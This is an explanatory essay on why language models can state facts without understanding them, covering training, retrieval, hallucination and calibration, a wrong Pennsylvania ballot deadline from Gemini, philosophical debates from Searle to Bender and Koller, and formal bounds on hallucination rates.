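# Why language models can state facts without understanding them or the consequences of being wrong

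## How language models come to state facts, and what understanding would add

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built around such models, and people constantly ask them factual questions, such as what year a treaty dates from, what dose a leaflet gives or when a ballot is due. The answers are often right, but the false ones tend to come in the same fluent, confident prose, so a reader who sees only the answer has little way to tell whether it is true. Philosophers, psychologists and engineers now ask whether a system that states a fact correctly also understands it, and whether anything in the system takes account of what happens to a person who relies on a wrong answer.

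### Learning to predict text

*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how a model predicts the next piece of text. The text is first split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each fragment with an identifying number. The network turns each of these numbers into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that adjust each one based on the others. The vector for "bat" might begin with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, but if "baseball" appears earlier in the passage, the layers may remove the animal features. The last layer estimates the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

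Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. It adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until these probabilities fit a huge collection of text. The score for a single prediction is the loss

$$-\log \hat{p}(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually came next and $\hat{p}$ is the probability that the model gave it. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. Training changes the weights, over and over, in whatever direction lowers the average. After "The capital of France is", a high probability for "Paris" lowers the loss, because people have written that sentence and others like it many times. The model picks up the fact in the course of learning how texts go on.

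That formula has no term for truth or harm. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that nobody has labelled the sentences in the training text "true" or "false"; the model gets only examples of fluent language. A token in a drug dose and a token in a limerick add the same penalty if the model gave them the same probability.

The trained system may be able to do more than the formula mentions. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, accepts "next-token predictor" as an accurate description of the mechanism but objects to its use as a complete account of what the system can do. The formula specifies what training rewards, and researchers have to run tests to find out what the weights come to contain as a result.

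### From predictor to assistant

A freshly pretrained model continues text, and post-training adapts it to answer questions. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on requests paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and further training makes the kinds of output they prefer more frequent. Developers of "reasoning" models add another round of training, after which the model writes out intermediate working before it replies. Lin stresses that all this training alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge. Products may put separate filters around a model, but its helpful manner is stored in those weights.

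A model's weights stay fixed after training, even during a conversation. To produce an answer, the product selects one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The selection usually involves some chance, so any one answer is a sample from a range of possible answers. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave incorrect answers to questions about how to vote in battleground states* describes answers that varied before the 2024 presidential election. Reporters asked ChatGPT for the deadline to mail in a ballot in North Carolina and got a wrong answer. When they asked again days later, one computer and one phone showed the right answer, but another phone still showed a wrong one. The difference may have come from chance in the selection or from different versions of the product on different devices.

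### Where a fact can come from

Lin calls the facts a model stores during training its parametric memory, and describes this memory as a lossy, biased compression of the training data. It is also out of date from the day training ends. Many products therefore add retrieval, in which the system searches the web or a database and places the passages it finds in the model's input before the model writes its answer. Lin cites a test of up-to-date knowledge called FreshQA, on which retrieval improved the accuracy of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, by 32.6 to 49.0 percent. Election deadlines are an obvious use. OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT now receives voting deadlines from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles them with state and local officials.

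Retrieval helps only as far as the retrieved page is accurate. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) opens with two answers that were faithful to their retrieved pages, but one page was a joke in a forum thread and the other a satirical article. The model had learned the right information in training. The opposite failure also occurs, and *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) cites earlier work in which models often kept to what they had learned in training when the supplied text contradicted it. This is useful if the text gives London as the capital of France, but harmful if the text is this year's election calendar. Unless the product shows its sources, the reader can't tell from the answer whether the model followed the text or its training.

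### Hallucination, abstention, calibration

OpenAI defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements that language models generate. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as the birthday is in autumn.

Some researchers use the word more broadly, for any output that lacks support in the training data or the prompt. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) follows a survey by Huang and colleagues in distinguishing factuality errors, which conflict with verifiable facts, from faithfulness errors, which depart from the text or instructions supplied. The answer that repeated a satirical article was a factuality error but not a faithfulness error, because it matched its source.

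Abstention means declining to answer, for example with "I don't know". It makes a third outcome beside right and wrong, and a score that reports only right answers hides it. OpenAI's figures for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how much can disappear that way:

| | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

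Overall, o4-mini gives slightly more right answers than GPT-5-thinking-mini. But when o4-mini gives an answer, it is right about one time in four, compared with a little under half the time for GPT-5-thinking-mini.

Confidence can mean the probability a model attaches to an answer or the assurance of its wording, and one can change without the other. Calibration is the match between confidence, expressed as a number, and how often the answers are right. Kalai and colleagues explain it with a weather forecaster, an example from the statistician A. P. Dawid. She is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days when she announces a 70 percent chance of rain. In a town where it rains three days in ten, a forecaster who announces 30 percent every morning is also calibrated, even though her forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

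Calibration can also change with training. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its success rate closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. The charts cover one model from 2023, so they show that post-training can disturb calibration, but not how much it does so in current systems.

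### Three abilities

People who say that an election clerk "knows the deadline" usually credit her with several abilities. She can state the date. She also understands what it means, so she can tell a man who brings his form three days late that it won't be accepted, and she would notice if a poster in the lobby gave a different date. And she considers the consequences of being wrong, so when in doubt she checks the date before telling a voter, though she might guess in a pub quiz. In people these abilities mostly occur together, so it is reasonable to hear someone state the correct date and assume they have the others. Whether the abilities also occur together in language models is an open question, so each needs separate evidence.

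A correct answer to a direct question is the sign that a model can state a fact. The answer should stay correct when the question is repeated or reworded, since one answer is only a sample of what the model might say.

The sign that a model grasps a fact is that it uses the fact correctly when the question does not spell it out, by applying it to a new case, drawing a consequence, or spotting a conflict. This is close to what Lin calls "functional understanding", roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, which he distinguishes from the embodied, experienced understanding of human beings. Philosophers dispute whether functional understanding counts as understanding, but it is observable either way.

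The sign that a system weighs consequences is that its behaviour changes when the stakes change but its available knowledge does not. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that an invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator. A system that weighed this difference might guess about the acronym but, at the same level of certainty, decline to guess about the elevator or go and check. Routine caution is not such a sign. CBS News found that ChatGPT's election answers often included advice to consult official sources, but if that advice accompanies sure and unsure answers alike, it doesn't indicate how risky any of them is. Even a real change in behaviour is evidence only about behaviour, since a model could have learned that texts about elevators contain warnings.

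A model also does not need much knowledge to respond well when it is uncertain. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori. A model that knows some Māori has a harder task, because it must judge how far to rely on what it knows.

### A deadline in Pennsylvania

Before the US elections of 3 November 2026, Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, tested eight models on election questions and found factual errors in almost 40 percent of the answers. According to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash gave 3 November as the deadline to request a mail-in ballot in Pennsylvania, when the true deadline was a week earlier. A voter who followed the answer, Forum AI wrote, "would have asked for a ballot too late to use it". Google told AFP that it had strict quality and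 policy protections for election topics.

According to Pennsylvania's official instructions, county offices had to receive applications by 5 p.m. on 27 October and completed ballots by 8 p.m. on 3 November. Gemini's answer therefore gave the deadline for returning a ballot as the deadline for applying for one. That date would have been correct for an emergency absentee ballot, which voters with an unexpected illness or a last-minute absence could request until 8 p.m. on election day.

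The answer is wrong as a statement of the ordinary deadline, and it looks doubtful that the model understood it. If the last day to request a ballot is also the last day for the county to receive it back, there is no time to mail it in either direction, and a postmark from that day does not count. Somebody who connected the date with its purpose would probably have paused there. The shared date is a reason to check the answer but not a contradiction, because the emergency procedure follows exactly that timetable.

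The harm from a wrong deadline depends on whether the date given is too early or too late. A voter who hears a date one week too early loses little by hurrying. A date one week too late can make the voter miss the chance to vote by mail, and someone who had long planned to be away on election day might not qualify for an emergency mail ballot. A careful adviser unsure which date was right would give the earlier one or send the voter to the county office. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a similar case from Michigan, in which Claude gave registration deadlines later than the true ones. Two such cases do not establish that models tend to err in the more harmful direction, since researchers and reporters naturally pick out the errors that could hurt someone.

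Taken alone, the Pennsylvania answer proves very little about understanding. People often mix up paired dates, and a poll worker who swapped these two could still know what an election is. Students bluff in exams, as Kalai and colleagues remark, but still understand many other things. The cause of the error is also unknown, because AFP did not publish the full answer or report whether Gemini had searched the web. The wrong date may have come from the model's weights, from an incorrect page, or from a misreading of a correct one. Infobae, an Argentine news site, noted that AFP gave neither the number of questions in Forum AI's study nor the scoring method. Gemini might also have given the right date if asked the same question an hour later.

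A tester could learn more by asking the model whether a Pennsylvania voter with no emergency, who hands in her application on 30 October, will get a mail ballot. If the model has just given 27 October as the deadline and now answers yes, it can state the fact but cannot use it. If it has given 3 November and answers yes, it has applied a false date correctly, which is more than reciting it. The tester could then add that the voter will be abroad on election day and has no other way to vote, and see whether the model checks the date before it answers.

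## Philosophical arguments about whether text alone can give understanding

Even if a model passed every test of this kind, in every state, some philosophers would still deny that it understands what a deadline is. Some of them doubt that any program can understand, and others doubt that text alone can connect words to the things they refer to. Three arguments dominate this debate. People often cite them together, but each gives a different reason for denying that models understand, so a reply that works against one may not answer another.

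### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, used the example of a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People infer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although this isn't in the story. Schank's program could give the same answer because it had stored information about restaurants. Drawing an unstated consequence is one sign of understanding that a tester would look for. Searle accepted that a program could do this but denied that doing so meant it understood the story.

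He imagined himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass him batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes, and he passes other symbols back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a story and some questions, and they call what he returns "answers". In time his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, equally well, but there he knows what the words mean. The argument can be set out in five steps:

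1. A computer program operates on symbols by their shape and takes no account of what they mean.
2. A person could carry out any such program by hand, including one whose answers match a native Chinese speaker's.
3. The person would not come to understand Chinese by doing so.
4. A computer running the program has nothing relevant to understanding that the person lacks.
5. Running a program is therefore not enough, by itself, for understanding.

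On this account, the computer lacks intentionality, the property that makes a thought a thought about something. Its symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics". Rules govern how they are arranged, but they have meaning only in the minds of the people who write the program or read the output. Searle accepted that some machines can think, since he counted brains as machines, and he allowed that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain might think too.

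The best-known answer is the systems reply, which says that the man is only one part of a larger system, including the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. Defenders of the reply can say that he now contains a second system, which understands Chinese although he doesn't. Searle objected that the only evidence for this is the quality of the answers, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. That seems right, but Searle's argument also relies on a disputed assumption, that any understanding inside the man would have to be the man's own.

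The Chinese room thought experiment describes a man shuffling paper, which greatly understates how much computation a language model does. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion weights and uses roughly two arithmetic operations per weight to produce one token. A man doing one operation a second would need about 11,000 years to produce a single token. It is hard to be confident about whether a process of that size would amount to understanding.

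None of the five steps is specific to text. When critics proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, Searle answered that the camera's signals would reach the man as more Chinese symbols, and he wouldn't know where they came from. He gave a similar answer to critics who proposed simulating a Chinese speaker's brain, with the man now opening and closing valves on water pipes that stand in for synapses. If the argument succeeds, it applies equally to a model trained on books, a model trained on film and a program that drives a car, so it gives no special reason to distrust learning from text.

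### A dictionary and an octopus

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, gives a reason to doubt that text alone can give understanding. He describes someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains some characters using other characters, so the learner never reaches anything she recognises. Codebreakers sometimes succeed at a similar task because they already speak a language and know a good deal about the world. Someone learning Chinese as a first language would have no such help.

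1. In a purely symbolic system, symbols connect only with other symbols.
2. Following those connections never leads to the things that the symbols stand for.
3. People who interpret the symbols draw on meanings in their own heads, as they do when they read a book.
4. If the system is to have meanings of its own, some of its symbols must connect with something other than symbols.

Harnad argued that the meanings of words ultimately rest on the senses. A person who sees horses forms internal copies of the shapes they cast on the eye, and learns to detect the features that separate horses from mules and donkeys. "Horse" then names a category she can recognise. She can learn other words from descriptions that use such names, so if she can recognise horses and stripes, she can learn "zebra" without seeing one. On this account, a text-trained system lacks the perception that would give its most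 elementary words meaning, though engineers might be able to add it. Not every word has to be tied directly to experience. Most people learn what an absentee ballot is by reading about it, and Harnad's argument allows this as long as the explanations end in words like "paper" and "day" that the reader has tied to experience.

His definition of a symbol system excludes neural networks, however, because he held that the patterns inside them do not combine according to a formal syntax. He proposed using networks to learn the perceptual features. A language model is a neural network trained on symbols, so the dictionary comparison fits its training data better than it fits how the model works.

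The training data are the target of Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They use "form" for anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, and define meaning as a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I,$$

a set of pairs $(e, i)$ in which $e$ is an expression and $i$ is a communicative intent, something a speaker can use the expression to get across. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. The intent behind "Open the window!" concerns a window, which is not a piece of language. From here the reasoning is short. Meaning relates expressions to intents, and intents concern things outside language. The training data of a language model contain only expressions. Expressions alone do not carry enough information to work out the relation, so a system trained on nothing else cannot learn meaning.

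In the accompanying thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting B's replies, and one day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to write that in response to similar messages. A is satisfied because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and begs for help making a weapon, and the octopus fails to help her.

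Searle's argument assumes that the machine answers perfectly. Bender and Koller predict that its answers will eventually go wrong, which makes their argument easier to test. They gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Anyone who has used a recent assistant would expect a more useful answer now. That counts against the prediction, but less than it might seem, because the octopus had overheard only two people, whereas a current model has been trained on a vast amount of advice about bears. A fair test would need an emergency unlike any that people have written about.

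Bender and Koller reserve the term "language model" for systems trained only to predict strings. Current assistants also undergo post-training, and many process images. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe systems that also act, observe the effects, and use that feedback to adapt. These additions would not change Searle's conclusion. They could meet Harnad's requirement if the system learns to pick out the things its words name. For Bender and Koller, the additions matter if they help the system work out what people mean.

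### Meaning from other words, other people and feedback

Much of meaning may not depend on contact with physical objects. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that the octopus story assumes that what a word refers to determines what it means. "Justice" refers to no physical object, and nobody has built a perpetual motion machine, yet both expressions are meaningful. They favour conceptual role semantics, the view that a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts. On this view, "deadline" gets its meaning from its links with "late", "before", "accept" and "refuse". Text is full of evidence about such links because people who have the concepts wrote it.

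They claim only that models probably capture important aspects of meaning, and that one would have to examine a model's internal states to find out. Part of their evidence is geometric. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes earlier work in which even word vectors far simpler than those in a current model matched people's ratings of how concepts relate.

Similarity is a weak kind of relation, though. "Early" and "late" appear in much the same sentences, as do the deadline for requesting a ballot and the deadline for returning it. A system could place each pair close together and still mix them up, which is roughly what Gemini did in Pennsylvania. Ned Block, who developed conceptual role semantics in the 1980s, required more than similarity. Concepts had to support inferences, and the whole network had to link perception to action. Millière and Buckner (2026), in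 *The Philosophy of Language Models*, consider it unclear whether next-token prediction produces these richer relations.

They also point out that it is hard to get from roles to truth. If somebody moves every date in an election calendar one week later, every date is wrong even though all the relations among the dates are unchanged. For example, applications still close the same number of days before ballots are due.

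Another reply concerns reference. In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that people can refer to things they know very little about. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because others in his linguistic community could tell the difference. Kripke argued that names work through a chain in which someone names a person or place and speakers pass the name on to one another. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) apply these ideas to language models. If a model counts as part of a linguistic community with the right history, its word "elm" can refer to elms even though it has never encountered one. On this view, the octopus's inability to pick out a coconut from a row of objects does not rule out its referring to coconuts, since Putnam could refer to elms without being able to pick one out.

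Whether Gemini's answer itself makes a false claim about a real place depends on whether the word "Pennsylvania" in it refers to the state. If the word refers to nothing until a reader interprets it, Gemini produced only a string of characters, and the false claim comes from the voter's interpretation.

Kripke required each speaker to intend to use a name as the previous speaker had, and it is doubtful whether a language model intends anything. Millière and Buckner report several ways around this problem. Koch (2025) argues that a model's design can replace the intention, since developers build the model to reproduce existing patterns of use. Pepp (2025) drops the requirement and allows mechanical repetition to pass on reference. Neither proposal easily covers new names. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) note that models can draw a picture out of typed characters and then give its parts names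 that they could not have borrowed from an earlier speaker.

Even if the reply succeeds, it establishes only reference, which is less than understanding. Putnam could refer to elms even though he couldn't tell them from beeches. Similarly, a man who repeats a deadline he has overheard refers to the right day even if he has no idea what is due.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2025) argue that post-training can do more. They start from a problem about error, which Millière and Buckner illustrate with a frog. A state in the frog's brain occurs when a fly passes, and sometimes when a bee passes. If the state stands for whatever causes it, it stands for "fly or bee" and is never mistaken. To count the bee as a mistake, we need to know what the state is supposed to detect, and many philosophers find the answer in its history. The state is there because detecting flies kept the frog's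 ancestors fed.

Pretraining also gives a model's internal states a history, but it preserves whatever helps to predict text, true or false. If most of the texts contain a falsehood, a state that leads the model to repeat it is working as it should. Mollo and Millière argue that feedback can give a state a different function, that of carrying information about the world. Suppose an internal state helps to produce the answer "Paris", human raters reward the answer because it is true, and training strengthens the state as a result. The state is now there partly because it helped the model get a fact about France right, so it has acquired this function and can fail at it. If this is correct, a camera and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding.

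The argument's scope depends on what the raters can check. They know that Paris is the capital of France, but few know the deadline for requesting a ballot in Pennsylvania. If they reward whichever answer sounds better informed, training strengthens the model's internal states that make answers sound well informed. The function might extend from facts that raters checked to facts they didn't, but that would need separate evidence.

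### Ability, internal model or experience

In a 2022 survey of 480 natural language processing researchers, 51 percent agreed that a model trained only on text could someday, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense, while 49 percent disagreed (cited in Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, 2023). The respondents knew how these systems worked, so ignorance of the technology can't explain the split.

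This is partly because they mean different things by "understand". If a model passes the whole Pennsylvania test, however the tester words the questions, someone who defines understanding by ability will say that it understands the deadline, at least to the extent tested.

If understanding requires an internal model of the world, correct answers may not be enough to show that a language model understands. It might have memorised them, much as a student can pass an exam by memorising the answers to old papers. On Millière and Buckner's minimal definition, a system has a world model if relations among its internal states mirror relations in the world and its success depends on them. Finding out whether language models meet that condition requires experiments on their internals.

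Someone who defines understanding by experience will say that neither kind of evidence is enough. In the Chinese room, the English and Chinese answers were equally good, and only the man inside could tell that he understood English but not Chinese. Critics asked Searle how he knew that other people understood anything, if not from their behaviour. He answered that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do.

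Each definition of understanding also determines what counts as evidence, which is why people talk past each other. A better test score will impress someone who cares about ability, but it won't change Searle's view. Millière and Buckner distinguish facts about a model before training, such as its objective and its data, from facts about what it does afterwards. Bender and Koller argue from the facts before training, while Piantadosi and Hill say explicitly that those facts cannot settle the matter. Millière and Buckner partly agree with Piantadosi and Hill. Like Lin, they reject the inference that a model can do only what developers trained it to do, which they call the "redescription fallacy".

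The dispute is partly about what the systems will do, so clarifying the vocabulary would not end it. If a model has only memorised many cases, it should fail on unfamiliar ones. But failures are hard to interpret. Keller and Eisenmann describe models that misjudged what a person knew about the contents of a transparent bag. Many of those errors went away once researchers spelled out what transparency implied, so the models apparently could track what someone believes but had missed that the person could see into the bag.

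Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that there may be several modes of understanding, each with its own strengths and limits. The voter in Pennsylvania cares about the system's ability. The Chinese room argument assumes that ability, so it can't help her decide whether to trust the date. The internal model matters to her indirectly, because testers can't try every case and what is inside the system affects how it will handle the cases they miss.

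### Plausibility in place of judgement

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, think that language models' answers would still be a problem if they were all correct. They coin the word "Epistemia" for a situation in which plausible wording replaces evaluation, giving a person "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment".

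They describe a language model as a graph in which each point is a token and each connection carries the probability of moving from one token to the next. The model produces an answer by taking a random walk through this graph, with probabilities that depend on the text so far. Nothing in the procedure distinguishes a true continuation from a false one. They then divide human judgement into seven stages, from perception to the weighing of values, and compare each with what they take to be its counterpart in a language model. People hear a tone of voice and see a facial expression, but the model gets a transcript, in which "say that again and see what happens" may not look like a threat. Where people organise what they perceive into objects and intentions, the model's tokenizer cuts up strings and may split "therapist" into "the rapist".

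The claim about correct answers makes most sense from the reader's side. When someone looks up a ballot deadline with a search engine, she gets a list of pages and has to notice which one belongs to the state government and which is four years old. If she asks a chatbot instead, she just gets a date. The date may be right, but she hasn't judged it to be right and, on this account, neither has the chatbot. She will probably accept the next answer without judging it either.

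Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning but reject the comparison between people and language models. They write that it sets a person with a body, colleagues, instruments and institutions against a bare model, without the retrieval system, interface, users or organisation that surround it in practice. Much of the contrast follows from that choice. Individual people often misread situations and are often surer than they should be. They are reliable largely when written records, replication and hostile reviewers catch their mistakes. A telescope doesn't perceive and a database has no memories of its own, but both contribute to knowledge when people use them within a practice that checks the results. On this view, one should ask which operation people have handed over to the machine, and where checking and responsibility remain.

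The election clerk illustrates their point. She is reliable about deadlines because she has an official calendar on her desk and a supervisor nearby. Without them, she may do no better than a chatbot when asked about a neighbouring state's rules. A chatbot that has the calendar may do nearly as well as she does at her desk.

Cabitza and Colombo also object to the graph, because a model computes each probability through many layers of processing and does not look it up in a fixed table of transitions. This objection applies more to the image of a graph than to the formula, since Quattrociocchi and colleagues let the probabilities depend on the whole preceding text. But a formula that general proves very little, because it fits anything that produces one word after another with some chance involved, including a person giving directions. It describes the output and leaves open whether the process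 behind it includes a model of the town.

The reply therefore seems right about the comparison, but it is less comforting for the reader who started the discussion. A hospital or a newspaper can put checks around a language model, while a voter alone with her phone has only the product's own checks and whatever checking she does herself. In her case, it is nearly accurate to describe the model as an isolated machine, though it would be fairer to compare it with her other sources, such as a neighbour or a poster.

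### Bullshit and assertion

Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (1986) offers another way to describe a speaker who doesn't judge whether his claims are true. Unlike a liar, who has to care about the truth in order to hide it, Frankfurt's bullshitter says whatever serves his purpose, such as impressing a crowd or getting through an interview. He doesn't care whether what he says is true, so it is still bullshit if it happens to be true.

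Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater apply this idea to chatbots in *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024). They dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the system normally perceives the world and has now misperceived it, whereas the same process produces both its true and its false statements. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, in which the speaker tries to mislead people about his aims, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, since its designers built it to write convincing, human-sounding text. Whether it also produces the hard kind depends on whether we can attribute intentions to it.

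The soft version is easier to defend, but it loses much of the blame in Frankfurt's charge. We blame the man in the interview because he could have cared about the truth and didn't. A broken thermometer has no concern for truth either, but we don't call it a bullshitter. Any blame here falls more naturally on the people who build the product or pass on its answers without reading them.

A second objection is that language models may no longer fit the description of bullshitters. Post-training can reward accuracy, and if Mollo and Millière are right, some of a model's internal states then have the function of representing the world accurately. GPT-5-thinking-mini also abstained on SimpleQA questions where a bullshitter would have guessed. Hicks and his co-authors could reply that training has merely made accuracy part of what sounds convincing. That is possible, but then a list of false answers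 would not be enough to show that a model is indifferent to the truth.

Another question is whether a chatbot's sentences are assertions at all. Robert Brandom's *Asserting* (1983) explains assertion as taking on a responsibility. Someone who asserts that ballots are due on Tuesday allows others to rely on the claim and repeat it, and owes them a justification if they challenge her. A clerk who gives the wrong date has to explain herself and take the statement back, and people trust her less afterward. A chatbot that is challenged will often produce an apology and some reasons, but its weights don't change, and the next voter who asks may get the same wrong date. On Brandom's account, it's hard to see who has taken responsibility for the chatbot's statement.

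People constantly report what ChatGPT "said", and Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that this verb casts the program as a speaker who means something. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) argue that we reliably identify acts such as answering a question, and that we describe them literally. They conclude that we have good reason to believe that chatbots answer questions, and therefore that they have the beliefs and intentions that answering involves. Freire and colleagues are unpersuaded, because people also read understanding into ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, and a more fluent system might only make the same mistake easier to keep up.

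The responsibility view has difficulties too. People make anonymous assertions, in graffiti or on websites, and nobody will ever hold them to account. Brandom can answer that they take on the responsibility and then dodge it, just as someone who borrows money under a false name still owes it. A chatbot is a harder case, because it's unclear whether there is anyone to take on the responsibility in the first place.

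Perhaps the company makes the assertion, as a railway company does when a recorded voice announces a platform, though the two cases differ. Someone at the railway wrote the announcement, or at least the template and timetable behind it, whereas nobody at Google had seen the sentence about Pennsylvania before the tester did. Brandom thinks an assertion gives others permission to rely on it, and companies tend to withhold that permission. CBS News found that many of ChatGPT's election answers advised users to check with official sources, which disclaims the date given in the answer. Courts may still hold a company liable, but that is a legal matter. If a local newspaper prints the same sentence, readers can ask the editor where the date came from, and the editor owes them a correction if it is wrong.

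## Why training produces true statements and fluent errors together

The training that led to Gemini's false sentence about Pennsylvania also produced a great many correct sentences. Models repeat some falsehoods from their training text, but Kalai and colleagues argued in a September 2025 preprint that a model trained on perfectly accurate text would still make things up. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. Half of the argument concerns pretraining, and the other half concerns what developers reward afterwards.

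### From writing statements to judging them

The argument starts with the claim that writing only valid statements is at least as hard as judging whether a given statement is valid. This is because a system that writes only valid statements has in effect judged every statement it might have written.

To make this precise, we can divide the plausible statements on a subject into a set of valid ones, $\mathcal{V}$, and a set of errors, $\mathcal{E}$. The training text is a finite sample from a distribution $p$ that gives errors zero probability. The pretrained model is another distribution, $\hat{p}$, over the statements it might write. Its error rate, $\mathrm{err}$, is the total probability it gives to statements in $\mathcal{E}$.

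Now imagine an exam, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. Half the questions are valid statements drawn from $p$, and half are errors picked at random, with every error equally likely. The model never sits this exam, but its probabilities can supply the answers. If it gives a statement a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors, count that as "valid", and otherwise as "invalid". The share of questions that this rule gets wrong is $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$. Then

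$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta .$$

The fraction $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is small whenever there are few correct statements and many incorrect ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their total probability under $p$.

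The proof covers two kinds of exam mistake. The first kind is errors that the model rates above the threshold. Each makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the exam, but the model writes it with a probability of more than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so these errors add at least twice as much to $\mathrm{err}$ as to $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$. The second kind is valid statements that the model rates at or below the threshold. Suppose they make up a share $s$ of $p$, and so $s/2$ of the exam. The model must then put at least $s - \delta$ of its probability at or below the threshold. Very little of that can fall on valid statements, because there are only $|\mathcal{V}|$ of them and each gets at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the rest falls on errors.

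For example, suppose the training sample never mentions a certain woman's birthday, and the model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, $1/365$. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is $1/364$. Every date's probability is just below the threshold, so the rule marks them all "invalid", including the right one. The right date makes up half the exam, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is one half. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The inequality gives a minimum error rate of $1 - 1/364$, and the actual rate is $364/365$. Both are about 99.7 percent.

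The inequality is informative only if $\delta$ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If a model gave its favoured statements too much probability overall, scaling them all down by the same factor would lower its average loss, and training is designed to find such reductions. A model that always wrote "I don't know" or only recited its training text would make no errors, but it would predict new text badly, which pretraining penalises.

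### Facts that appear once

The exam is hardest when there is no pattern to learn. In Kalai and colleagues' arbitrary-facts model, each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. Birthdays come close to this, since knowing ten thousand of them doesn't help someone guess another person's.

For such facts, the error rate depends on how many of them the training text mentions only once. Let $N$ be the number of training examples and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of questions that the examples answer exactly once, ignoring any "I don't know". The singleton rate is $\mathrm{sr} = |\mathcal{S}|/N$. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

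$$\mathrm{err} \ge \mathrm{sr} - \delta - \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{2}{m} + \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions has, or 364 for birthdays. If a fifth of the birthday facts appear exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The "about" depends on the size of the collection. With a hundred million examples, $\varepsilon$ takes off only two percentage points, but with one million it takes off about twelve. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated method exists whose error rate is hardly above the singleton rate, so no much higher floor is possible.

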